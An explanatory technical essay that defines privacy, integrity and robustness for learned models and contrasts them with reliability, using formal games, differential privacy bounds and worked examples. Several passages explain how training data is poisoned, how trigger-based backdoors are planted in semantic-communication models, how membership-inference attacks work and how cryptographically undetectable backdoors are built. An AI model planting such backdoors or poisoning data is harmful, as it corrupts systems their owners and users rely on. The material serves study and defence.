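# Privacy, Integrity and Robustness as Security Objectives for Learned Models, and How They Differ from Reliability

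## From protecting messages to protecting learned behaviour

Privacy, integrity and robustness are security objectives for learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a function to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Each is defined against an adversary who deliberately tries to make the system fail and can adapt to its defences. Reliability is the older engineering goal of performing correctly when nobody is attacking. Conventional computer security protects messages, the secret keys that encrypt them and the protocols that govern their exchange. A system built on a learned model needs all of that protection, but its owners must also protect what the model has learned to do, because an adversary can extract information from that behaviour or change it even when every message arrives intact.

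Developers train a model by feeding it examples while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its mistakes. In a neural network, the kind of model behind today's general-purpose AI, the parameters include the weights, which set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. During inference, which follows training, the model takes a new input and computes an output, which may be a label, a sentence or a steering command. What an image classifier has learned about stop signs is stored in its parameters rather than written in its code, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood. An adversary can tamper with the training data, the parameters or the inputs, and can study the outputs for what they reveal.

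### Reliability and security before learned models

The vocabulary is older than these systems. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) says that a system delivers correct service when it does what it is meant to do, and defines a failure as a departure from correct service. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and confidentiality is the absence of unauthorised disclosure of information. A system can easily be available without being reliable. For example, a server that crashes for one second in every hour is available more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it cannot complete a calculation that needs two hours without a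 break.

In this scheme, security is not a separate attribute but the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which engineers call the CIA triad. For security, "improper" means "unauthorised".

Avižienis and colleagues call the cause of a failure a fault, and they classify human-made faults by motive. People introduce malicious faults, such as viruses, Trojan horses and intrusion attempts, to cause harm. They aim to halt the service, access confidential information or modify the system improperly, which threaten the triad of availability, confidentiality and integrity respectively. Nonmalicious faults include unnoticed slips and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, as when an operator breaks a procedure without realising the consequences. Natural faults, such as those caused by cosmic rays or decaying hardware, involve no human action.

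The 2004 definition of reliability does not exclude attacks, since a flood of hostile traffic interrupts correct service just as a burnt-out power supply does. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines reliability more narrowly, as an AI system consistently performing its intended function in the conditions its designers planned for. Reliability contrasts with the security objectives only in a narrow sense like this, where it means continuing correct service under ordinary use, natural variation and accidental faults, with no adversary assumed.

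### Murphy's computer and Satan's

An attacker can make a flaw do damage more often than ordinary use would. Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for one input in a million. In ordinary use the flaw may go unnoticed for years, but an attacker who finds that input can supply it every time.

In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham gave the contrast its best-known names. They wrote about cryptographic protocols, in which machines exchange perhaps two to five messages to identify users and authenticate transactions. They compared a network under an opponent's control to Satan's computer, which gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, stands for ordinary engineering, in which a more or less good machine runs a probably rather bad program and things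 fail by accident.

One of their cases comes from a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep paying out while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's account number, $A$, and encrypted PIN, $E_K(P)$, on the card's magnetic strip. Every cash machine had a copy of the key $K$ and could check the PIN a customer typed. A thief with a card-encoding machine replaced the account number on his own card with a victim's number, $V$, and left $E_K(P)$ unchanged. The cash machine compared the thief's PIN with the encrypted one, found a match and took the money from account $V$. The thief taught others the trick. After at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity, the bank moved to fully online checking.

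The fault was that nothing linked the PIN to the account; the cipher itself had not been broken. Encrypting the two together, as $E_K(A, P)$, fixes this, because a PIN belonging to one account then cannot be used with another. Interbank standards already called for this, but the bank's system was older than the standards. Protecting a protocol meant finding and closing such omissions, which was hard. Anderson and Needham report that one flaw went unnoticed for twelve years and another, in a protocol Needham had helped to design, for seventeen. They mainly advised designers to be explicit, both by stating in each message whose it is, what it is for and when it was fresh, and by writing down their goals and assumptions.

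To follow that advice, a designer must be able to write down what the system should do with each message. Nobody can do this in full for a learned model.

### Correct bits, wrong meaning

Semantic communication, a technique proposed for future wireless networks, puts a learned model in the message path. The transmitter sends the meaning a task needs rather than an exact copy of the data. For example, a neural network called a semantic encoder compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers. A semantic decoder at the other end turns the list back into an image, or directly into a decision, using background knowledge that both ends share.

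Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, use this technology to describe a change in what security has to cover. They argue that older systems were correct when they reproduced symbols faithfully, and that failures showed up as decoding errors, lost packets or violated cryptographic checks. Systems with learned components "must protect learned behavior itself", because an adversary can exploit what the model has learned without disturbing any packets. This slightly oversimplifies older systems, which could also fail without such signs. The British cash machines lost money even though their check passed, and they raised no alarm. Learned systems differ in how they can be repaired. The bank's engineers could find the missing rule and add it, whereas the encoder's mapping from images to numbers never existed as a set of rules.

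*Secure Digital Semantic Communications* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in links that send learned features as ordinary bits. In an invented example based on this weakness, a roadside camera reports to an approaching car. The camera's encoder turns each image into a pair of numbers, and the camera and the car hold the same codebook of four standard pairs.

| Bits sent | Codebook entry | What the car's decoder makes of it |
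|---|---|---|
| 00 | (0.9, 0.1) | road clear |
| 01 | (0.1, 0.9) | pedestrian ahead |
| 10 | (0.9, 0.9) | stopped vehicle |
| 11 | (0.1, 0.1) | road closed |

A pedestrian steps out, and the encoder produces (0.2, 0.8). The nearest codebook entry is 01, at a squared distance of 0.02, against 0.50 for entries 10 and 11 and 0.98 for entry 00, so the camera sends the bits 01. It encrypts them and attaches a sequence number and an authentication tag, a short code that only a holder of the shared key can compute. The car receives 01 exactly, with a valid tag and a new sequence number. But an adversary has already slipped the car a codebook update that swaps entries 00 and 01, so the car looks up 01, finds (0.9, 0.1), and reports a clear road.

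The bit error rate is zero, so resending the message repeats the mistake, and an error-correcting code would only ensure that 01 arrives as 01. The receiver also misreads every pedestrian as a clear road for as long as the false codebook stays in place. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G (2026)*, a review of the field, credits Wang and Guo with establishing this kind of attack, in which a few misaligned updates to the shared knowledge lead a receiver to accept garbled content with high confidence. None of the systems in the review could detect the attack.

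Long-established protections would stop the attack as described. If the car accepts only updates that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, it will reject the forged codebook. Chen and colleagues recommend such authenticated updates, along with authenticated encryption, defences against replayed messages, strict checks that both ends hold the same codebook version, and a ban on rolling back to earlier versions. The version check also catches accidental mismatches, in which the car missed an update and still holds last month's codebook with its entries in a different order. A missed update is a reliability fault rather than an attack, although the passengers could not tell it from a forged one.

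Zhang and colleagues also hold that encryption, authentication and error control remain necessary. These measures burden small devices. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G*, one family of signatures designed to withstand quantum computers takes 2,420 to 4,595 bytes, while the low-power radio links in question carry at most 48 to 125 bytes per unit. A single signature therefore needs 20 to 95 units, which cancels the energy savings from semantic compression.

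These measures would not help in two variations of the story. In the first, the manufacturer trained the new codebook on data that an adversary had altered. The signature is still valid, because it certifies who issued the file, not what the file will do. In the second, the codebook is sound, but the adversary uses a printed pattern on a coat to shift the encoder's output from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.4). The nearest entry is now 00, at a squared distance of 0.18, so the camera encrypts, authenticates and delivers intact the false message that the road is clear.

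Earlier experiments had shown that a better signal can help the attacker. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022), in *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks*, simulated a link that sent handwritten digits as raw signal values, without bits or cryptographic checks. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. They added the trigger, a plus sign covering nine of the 784 pixels, to some training images of one digit and relabelled those images as another, by default a 4 as a 9. After training, a 4 with the plus sign tended to come out at the receiver as a 9, while images without it came through almost normally. The attack succeeded more often as the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0 to 10 decibels, because a cleaner channel also delivers the trigger more faithfully.

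Sagduyu and colleagues therefore suggest lowering the transmitter's power to a level where ordinary images still get through but the backdoor is much less effective. An engineer who cared only about reliability would raise the power. Their test used small images and gave the attacker control of training labels, so it demonstrates a mechanism but gives little evidence of how often anyone could use it. *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (2026) extends the attack to a receiver that serves two transmitters. A trigger waveform sent over the air changes the meaning the receiver recovers from one transmitter, while accuracy on clean signals stays near normal for both.

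### The three objectives in words

Privacy means that a model's outputs and internal representations do not let an observer infer sensitive facts about its inputs or training data. Confidentiality is an older and wider concept that covers any unauthorised disclosure, including theft of stored records or of the model itself. Encryption protects confidentiality well but only partly protects privacy. It keeps strangers from reading the camera's messages, but the car has to read them, and a code with more than two bits might also reveal to the car's owner who the pedestrian was. The same limit applies to training. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, point out that even when cryptographic methods hide the data throughout training, the resulting model can still reveal some of it to anyone allowed to query it.

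Integrity means that the model behaves as its owners intended even when someone manipulates its training data, parameters or inputs. The poisoned codebook and the plus-sign backdoor both violate integrity.

Robustness is a limit on the worst loss an adversary can cause by altering inputs within a stated set of changes, called the perturbation set. It is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the adversary can see, what they can change and what counts as their success. For example, a camera model may be robust to small printed patterns but vulnerable to large ones. Avižienis and colleagues instead use "robustness" to mean dependability despite any external fault, including cosmic rays. Many engineers also call a model robust if it copes with rain, blur or rewording that nobody chose in order to cause a failure. This property, called corruption robustness, concerns average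 performance and belongs with reliability.

Integrity and robustness overlap. The patterned coat causes both a robustness failure, because a permitted change to the input produces a large loss, and an integrity failure, because the system no longer does what its owners intended. Vassilev and colleagues therefore list altered inputs and poisoned training data together as integrity violations. But integrity can fail without a robustness failure when the adversary doesn't alter any input at the time of use. The poisoned codebook, for example, misreads ordinary pictures of pedestrians, so limiting what altered inputs can do offers no protection against it.

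Zhang and colleagues do not include availability, the remaining member of the triad, among their objectives for learned behaviour, though they consider attacks on it elsewhere. They give no reason for the omission. A reasonable one is that availability concerns whether authorised users get correct service when they need it, which engineers already consider for every server and network, while privacy, integrity and robustness concern what a model's answers reveal and who can change them. This division is one of convenience, because some attacks on availability also work through the model. Vassilev and colleagues, who treat availability as a main target of attackers in its own right, list poisoned data that can ruin a model's accuracy for everyone, and attacks on its energy use and response time by adversaries who can only send queries.

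## Formal definitions of reliability and of the three objectives

The mathematical definitions of reliability, robustness, privacy and integrity use mostly the same terms. Let $f$ be a learned model, $x$ an input and $y$ the correct answer. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that is larger for worse mistakes. In the simplest case, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one. The definitions differ in what is random, what an adversary chooses, and whether the correct answer must be known.

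### Reliability as an average over ordinary use

Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary use, meaning the mix of inputs and correct answers that comes up when nobody is attacking. The expected loss is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over cases from $D$. With a loss of 0 or 1, this is the error rate. Each failure counts in proportion to how often it comes up, so a flaw that affects one input in a million barely registers.

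An average success rate doesn't measure how consistently a model succeeds on the same input. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an AI agent (a system in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks) may complete a task once and fail at it the next time. If an agent has a 0.95 probability of success on each run of any task, and the runs are independent, it succeeds eight times in a row with probability $0.95^8$, or about 66 per cent. An agent that succeeds every time at 95 per cent of its tasks and fails every time at the rest has the same average, but its chance of eight successes in a row on a randomly chosen task is 95 per cent.

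Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate these two agents with a measure called outcome consistency. They run each task several times, record the share of successes $p$, and give the task a score of

$$(2p - 1)^2.$$

Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all the tasks. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when success and failure are equally likely. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives $1 - 4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. An agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on every task scores 0.81, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores the maximum of 1, so the measure means little without the agent's accuracy. It also overstates the consistency of erratic agents when there are few runs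 per task. With eight runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0.125 on average instead of 0.

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows). They measure all four under natural variation and accidental faults, not attacks. They define robustness as accuracy under tool failures, rearranged data fields or reworded instructions, divided by accuracy in normal conditions and capped at 1. This is corruption robustness, since nobody picks the rewording that does the most damage. They keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. Reliability engineers therefore also care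 about the worst outcomes, but they consider them at the rate they occur in ordinary use.

### Robustness as an average of worst cases

For robustness, an adversary changes each input before the model receives it. Let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set for input $x$, and let $u$ be one of the changes in it. Zhang and colleagues give the standard definition of robust risk, which in this notation is

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sup_{u\in S(x)} \ell(f(x+u), y)\Big].$$

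The symbol $\sup$ means the largest value the loss can reach. The input is still drawn at random, so the outer average is unchanged. The adversary sees each input before choosing the change that maximizes the loss, so the change can differ from one input to the next. If the set of allowed changes includes making no change, robust risk is never lower than the ordinary expected loss. Enlarging the set can never reduce robust risk.

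Replacing the worst change with a random one turns the formula into a measure of corruption robustness. The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose that for every input, one allowed change in a thousand fools a classifier. Random changes cause an error 0.1 per cent of the time, but the robust risk is 100 per cent because the adversary always picks a change that causes an error.

The formula keeps the same correct answer $y$ for every altered input, so the perturbation set must contain only changes that preserve that answer. If the set allowed a spammer to rewrite an advert as a dinner invitation, the formula would count a filter's correct decision to deliver the invitation as an error. The supremum is hard to compute for a large neural network. If an attack succeeds on 20 per cent of inputs, the robust risk is at least 20 per cent, but it could be higher because a better attack might exist.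 Certified defences, which Zhang and colleagues describe as formal guarantees for a stated perturbation set, give an upper bound on the risk.

### Privacy as a guessing game

Cryptographers often define security through a game between a challenger, who runs the system, and an adversary, who tries to guess a secret. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematic review of such games for machine learning, start from the membership game that Yeom and colleagues set out in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017). It goes as follows:

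1. The challenger draws $n$ records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin.
3. If the coin shows heads, the challenger picks one of the training records at random. If it shows tails, the challenger draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The adversary receives that record, the trained model, and a description of the training method and the population.
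5. The adversary guesses how the coin fell, and wins if the guess is right.

An adversary who ignores the model and guesses will win half the time, so researchers report the adversary's advantage, which is twice the probability of winning, minus 1. The advantage is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an adversary who always wins. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain infection, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data also learns that the neighbour had the infection.

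A good adversary looks for signs that the model is unusually confident about the record. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) derives an approximation to the best possible guess. The adversary trains several "shadow" models on similar data, then divides the target model's confidence in the record's correct label by the shadow models' average confidence. If the target model's confidence is 98 per cent and the shadow models' average is 70 per cent, the ratio is 1.4, and the estimated probability of membership is $1.4/2.4$, or 58 per cent. The adversary needs only to query the target model and read its confidence in its answers.

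When the challenger picks the record at random, as above, the game measures the average person's risk. Salem and colleagues note that the risk for unusual people can be much higher, and that an attack with about 50 per cent accuracy overall can still do well against particular individuals. If the adversary chooses the record, the game measures the worst-case risk instead. Some researchers also report how many members an attack identifies while mislabelling very few non-members as members.

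The source of the non-members matters too. Lassila and colleagues draw them only from records outside the training set, which can let an adversary infer membership from the record alone. Suppose half the records in a population are identical blank forms. A large training set will almost certainly contain one, so a blank form will hardly ever appear as a non-member. An adversary who answers "member" for blank forms and "non-member" for everything else wins about three-quarters of the time without using the model. Salem and colleagues give a general version of this example and credit the warning to Yeom and colleagues.

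### Differential privacy and its limit on guessing

The membership game tests one adversary at a time. Differential privacy limits all of them at once, through a condition on the training algorithm. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, state the usual definition. An algorithm $M$ that involves chance is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of data sets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

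$$P(M(X)\in O) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(X')\in O) + \delta.$$

Here the output is the trained model. The parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much one record can shift the probability of any result, and $\delta$ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which is zero in the "pure" version. The probabilities come from randomness in training, typically noise that the developer adds on purpose. Hopkins and colleagues let two data sets differ by replacing a record, while others let them differ by adding or removing one. The limit on guessing below uses the second convention because the adversary wants to know whether a person's record is in the data.

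Consider an adversary who knows every training record except one and wonders whether Anna's is among them. Only two data sets are possible, one with her record and one without. Let $\lambda$ be the adversary's initial probability that the record is there, which makes the initial odds $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. After seeing the trained model $\theta$, the adversary updates by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(\text{in}\mid\theta)}{P(\text{out}\mid\theta)} = \frac{P(\theta\mid\text{in})}{P(\theta\mid\text{out})}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

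The inequality defines pure differential privacy, under which the presence of one record can make any model at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. An adversary who starts at even odds that Anna's record is present ends with odds of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ to 1, or a probability of at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, this is $2.718/3.718$, or about 73 per cent. By the same argument in reverse, the adversary cannot become more than 73 per cent sure that her record is absent. Lassila and colleagues give the general formula for other starting points, which yields the following limits.

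| $\varepsilon$ | Highest certainty from a 50% start | Highest certainty from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60.0% |

Researchers took several years to reach this limit for the membership game. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* proved that the advantage is at most $e^{\varepsilon}-1$, but at $\varepsilon = 1$ this bound is 1.72, which is uninformative because no advantage can exceed 1. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) lists later improvements that lowered the limit on accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ first to 82 per cent and then to 73 per cent. With the allowance $\delta$ included, the best of them limits the advantage to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+2\delta)/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$. According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), this limit holds even if the adversary chooses the whole data set and the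 records to tell apart, and in some cases an adversary reaches it exactly.

Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, point out that this is a worst-case guarantee, because it holds for every possible data set and against an attacker who knows everyone else's record. They suggest that this may be more than practical applications need. A large $\varepsilon$ such as 5 guarantees almost no protection against that attacker, but an attacker who knows less may still fail.

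### Training records and a user's input

Differential privacy, as defined here, protects people whose records are in the training data. NIST likewise describes it as a way to quantify the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. It does not protect what a user types into the finished model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) treats protecting training data and protecting user data as separate problems, and considers leaks of user data more serious in systems that act on a user's behalf. An e-mail assistant whose training was perfectly private could still copy a user's medical question into a message to a stranger.

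A similar game defines privacy for inputs. The challenger flips a coin to choose between two possible messages and feeds the chosen one to the model. An observer sees the model's output, or the internal representation it computes, and guesses which message went in. How the developer trained the model may make no difference, since even a program with no training data can repeat what a user typed.

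Differential privacy also does not stop a model from revealing general facts about a population, because it guarantees only that adding one record will make little difference. Salem and colleagues distinguish attribute inference, in which the adversary infers a missing detail about someone in the training data, from model inversion, in which the target can be anyone in the population. If a model has learned that most people who take a certain pill have diabetes, an adversary can apply that to people who were not in the training data. Salem and colleagues call it debatable whether this is a privacy risk. Because the guarantee covers a single record, a person who contributed hundreds of records gets weaker protection.

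### Integrity as a game about intended behaviour

A game for integrity can borrow its limit on the adversary from statistics. In the strong contamination model, which Hopkins and colleagues trace to the 1960s, an adversary replaces up to a fraction $\eta$ of the samples with anything at all. With $n$ training records, that allows $k = \eta n$ changes. The game then runs as follows:

1. The challenger draws $n$ training records.
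2. The adversary inspects them and replaces up to $k$.
3. The challenger trains the model on the result.
4. The challenger draws an ordinary task $x$, which may come with content for the model to read, such as a web page. If the threat model allows it, the adversary rewrites that content.
5. The adversary wins if the model's response lies outside $A(x)$, the set of responses that its owners intend for the task.

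If the adversary can change only training records, the resulting integrity risk is

$$I_k = \mathbb{E}_{X}\Big[\sup_{X':\, d(X,X')\le k} P_x\big(f_{X'}(x)\notin A(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $d(X, X')$ counts the records that differ and $f_{X'}$ is the model trained on $X'$. An adversary with a particular target would also choose $x$, or limit it to one kind of task. If $k$ is zero and nobody rewrites anything, the formula gives the rate of unintended responses in ordinary use, which is a measure of reliability. If $k$ is zero and the adversary can rewrite the content within a perturbation set, the game measures robust risk, with a loss of 1 for any response outside the intended set. A version for tampered parameters would let the adversary edit the model itself after step 3.

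The definition needs the set $A(x)$ because a change in the model's responses is not enough to show that an adversary has violated integrity. Owners also change their models' behaviour all the time with new data, and an observer who sees only the old and new responses cannot tell an update from an attack. Using the clean model as the standard instead of $A(x)$ would not help much, because every mistake it makes would then count as intended.

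The membership game does not require a statement of what the model is for. The adversary wins by correctly guessing a coin flip, and a computer can check the guess. A model that gives the same answer to every question, whatever its training data, is perfectly private and nearly useless. Privacy in the everyday sense is harder to separate from the model's purpose, because someone has to decide which facts are sensitive. Differential privacy avoids that decision by protecting every record equally. Villa and colleagues consider this excessive and argue that it conflicts with usefulness, but they concede that protecting only the confidential facts requires some way to recognise them.

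The adversary's goal determines which security objective an attack threatens, so an attack that poisons data is not necessarily an attack on integrity. Salem and colleagues describe a version of the membership game in which the adversary also contributes training records but still wins only by guessing which other record the challenger used.

| Definition | Averaged over | Maximised over | Who chooses what varies | Needs intended behaviour? |
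|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (expected loss) | Ordinary inputs | Nothing | Nobody | Yes |
| Robustness (robust risk) | Ordinary inputs | Changes in the perturbation set | The adversary, after seeing each input | Yes |
| Privacy (membership game) | Training sets, challenge records and coin flips | Ways of guessing | Chance, unless the adversary picks the record | No |
| Privacy (differential privacy) | Chance within training | Pairs of data sets that differ in one record, and sets of outputs | In effect, the adversary | No |
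| Integrity (up to $k$ altered records) | Clean training sets and ordinary tasks | Alterations to the records | The adversary, before training | Yes |

A low average risk can leave some people less protected than others. For example, a robust risk of 1 per cent could mean that an adversary can fool the model on every input from one small group of users and on none from anyone else. Differential privacy does not average over people or data sets, so its guarantee is as strong for the most unusual person as for everyone else.

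### Completeness and security in one framework

In March 2026, Villa and colleagues published a single framework that defines good behaviour with and without an adversary. They describe an AI system as two procedures, LEARN and INFER. LEARN builds a model over one or more rounds, using data that the system collects from a large source. INFER takes a prompt, a context and the model, and returns a result. The context may include the developer's instructions, stored documents and the output of tools.

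Both games end by applying the same predicate, $\phi$ (phi), a rule that returns true if a result is acceptable for its prompt and context and false otherwise. Acceptable means correct, useful and harmless. If a user asks when the next meeting is and the system replies that it follows the current one, $\phi$ is false because the reply is correct but useless. The predicate depends on the application, and Villa and colleagues stress that nobody can implement it as a program. A laboratory can run the membership game thousands of times automatically, but it would need human judges or an imperfect substitute to run these two games.

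In the completeness game, the system trains without interference. An algorithm $\mathcal{B}$ then supplies a prompt and a context without access to the model, and the game succeeds if the result satisfies $\phi$. The system is $p$-complete if this happens with probability at least $p$ for every efficient algorithm $\mathcal{B}$. Villa and colleagues present completeness as expected behaviour in the absence of an adversary, but it is stricter than reliability because it must hold even when $\mathcal{B}$ does not behave like an ordinary user. For example, $\mathcal{B}$ can read the same data source, so it could train its own copy of the model and search for prompts on which the copy fails.

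The security game gives the adversary some combination of four powers, which the threat model lists in advance:

- seeing the model;
- altering the data in a round of learning;
- sending the model queries before the final attempt;
- supplying the context at run time.

The adversary always chooses the prompt. It wins if the result violates $\phi$, unless another predicate, $\psi$, marks the win as trivial. Its advantage is its probability of winning minus $1-p$, the rate of bad results that completeness already allows. For example, if a system is 0.98-complete and an adversary can get an unacceptable result 30 per cent of the time, the advantage is 0.28. The system is secure if no efficient adversary's advantage exceeds a small stated limit.

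The predicate $\psi$ helps determine which poisoning attacks count as integrity violations. Villa and colleagues introduce it to exclude an attacker who controls all the training data, teaches the model that elephants can fly, and then asks whether elephants can fly. But many real poisoning attacks do the same thing on a smaller scale, with someone planting a falsehood in the data and waiting for the model to repeat it. If $\psi$ excludes too much, it leaves out attacks that integrity is supposed to cover. The game described earlier avoids this problem by limiting the adversary to $k$ records, but anyone using it must then justify the choice of $k$.

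Because $\phi$ can combine several requirements, the framework puts confidentiality, integrity and availability into one game. A result that leaks a user's data violates $\phi$ just as a wrong answer does. The framework also lets designers divide the work between models. Villa and colleagues propose pairing a model that suggests results with another that accepts or rejects them. If one is 0.99-complete and the other 0.97-complete, the pair is at least 0.96-complete, since at worst their failures never coincide. However, the score from a single game does not show which objective failed.

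### One spam filter on all four definitions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company trains a small spam filter on 10,000 of its employees' messages, using a differentially private method with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$. The filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the total is above zero. The company tests it on 100 spam messages and 100 ordinary ones.

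The filter lets through six spam messages and blocks four ordinary ones, so it makes 10 mistakes in 200 and its expected loss is about 5 per cent. The chance that it handles all of the next eight messages correctly is about 66 per cent. Its outcome consistency is a perfect 1 because, once trained, it always gives the same result for the same message, including the ten it gets wrong.

For robustness, the company assumes that spammers may add up to two words to a message and that ordinary senders change nothing. The word with the lowest weight in the filter's vocabulary is "minutes", at −1.5, so the worst change is to add it twice, which lowers the total by 3. Of the 94 spam messages that the filter blocked, 40 had totals of 3 or less and now get through. With the original ten errors, that makes 50 errors in 200 messages, a robust risk of 25 per cent. When the company adds two random words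 instead, the filter makes 12 errors, or 6 per cent.

To measure privacy, a tester plays 1,000 rounds of the membership game, training a new filter each time, and guesses correctly in 560 (56 per cent), an advantage of 0.12. Differential privacy guarantees that no adversary can expect to do better than 73 per cent, an advantage of 0.46. The best adversary's true success rate lies between these two figures, allowing for sampling error in the 1,000 rounds. Neither the test nor the guarantee covers the privacy of incoming mail. For example, a colleague who knows that a message was either a pharmacy advert or a clinic appointment, and sees only that the filter blocked it, can be fairly sure it was the advert.

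The integrity test concerns a shop called Orchid Pharmacy. The filter blocks 29 of its 30 latest adverts. The shop's owner then gains access to the training data and relabels 20 old Orchid adverts as ordinary mail, so $k$ is 20. After retraining, the filter blocks only two of the 30, so the rate of unintended responses to Orchid's adverts rises from 3 per cent to 93 per cent. A cleverer choice of 20 records might raise it further. The company's 200 test messages include no adverts from Orchid, and the retrained filter still makes ten mistakes on them.

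If the employees had instead asked to receive Orchid's adverts, the company might have made the same 20 changes itself, and the retrained filter would behave the same. But the 28 delivered adverts would now be correct responses, and the two blocked ones would be the mistakes.

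## What has been proved about how the objectives relate

A single model that meets one objective but fails another proves that the first does not guarantee the second, and such models are easy to build.

A spam filter that delivers every message is perfectly private, as is any model whose answers never vary. Spammers gain nothing by altering their messages, and nobody can poison the filter. But it is wrong half the time in a mailbox that is half spam. Whether it counts as robust depends on the measure. An adversary cannot raise its error rate, but its robust risk is still 50 per cent because robust risk includes ordinary mistakes.

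Another filter stores its 10,000 training messages and gives each new message the label of the most similar stored one. With enough examples this can be accurate. But if the filter also reports the distance to the closest match, an adversary can recognise a training message by its distance of zero, and will win the membership game almost every time. Robustness doesn't prevent such leaks either. If any accurate and robust filter were changed to also report whether each message was in its training data, its decisions would stay the same on every input, so its error rate and robust risk wouldn't change, but the membership adversary's advantage would rise to nearly 1.

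Suppose a contractor delivers a good filter with one extra rule, which lets through any message containing a certain string of 20 random letters. There are about $2\times10^{28}$ such strings. The company's 200 test messages will not contain the right one, and a machine that tried a billion strings a second would need more than 600 billion years to try them all. The rule does not depend on the training records, so a differentially private filter stays private. But the filter has lost its integrity, since the contractor can now send anything past it. It has also lost its robustness if the perturbation set lets spammers add a word, though the robust risk does not change if they may change only punctuation.

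An auditor who read this filter's code would find the rule. A more careful contractor can prevent that.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate model and keeps a secret key. It can then sell applicants a service that changes a few details of their applications, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank's model approves the loan.

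The malicious trainer produces a classifier and a key. Given the key and any input, a second algorithm finds a nearby input for which the classifier gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from one that honest training would have produced. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

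The first theorem covers a bank that can query the model but not look inside. It applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. The trainer treats part of each input as a message and the rest as a possible digital signature on it, then adds a routine that checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the routine controls the output. Only the holder of the secret key can make a valid signature, so nobody else can find an input on which the tampered and original models differ. Seeing some backdoored inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. However, anyone with full access to the model can find the signature check.

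The second theorem hides the backdoor even from a bank that has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer that use "random Fourier features". The trainer draws the first layer's weights $g_i$ at random, leaves them alone, and fits only the output weights $w_i$:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

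The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The $g_i$ look like ordinary Gaussian noise but contain a periodic pattern along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every term by about half a period, so every cosine changes sign and the decision flips. Anyone who could detect the pattern could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and use as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Unlike in the signature version, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, and then use it themselves.

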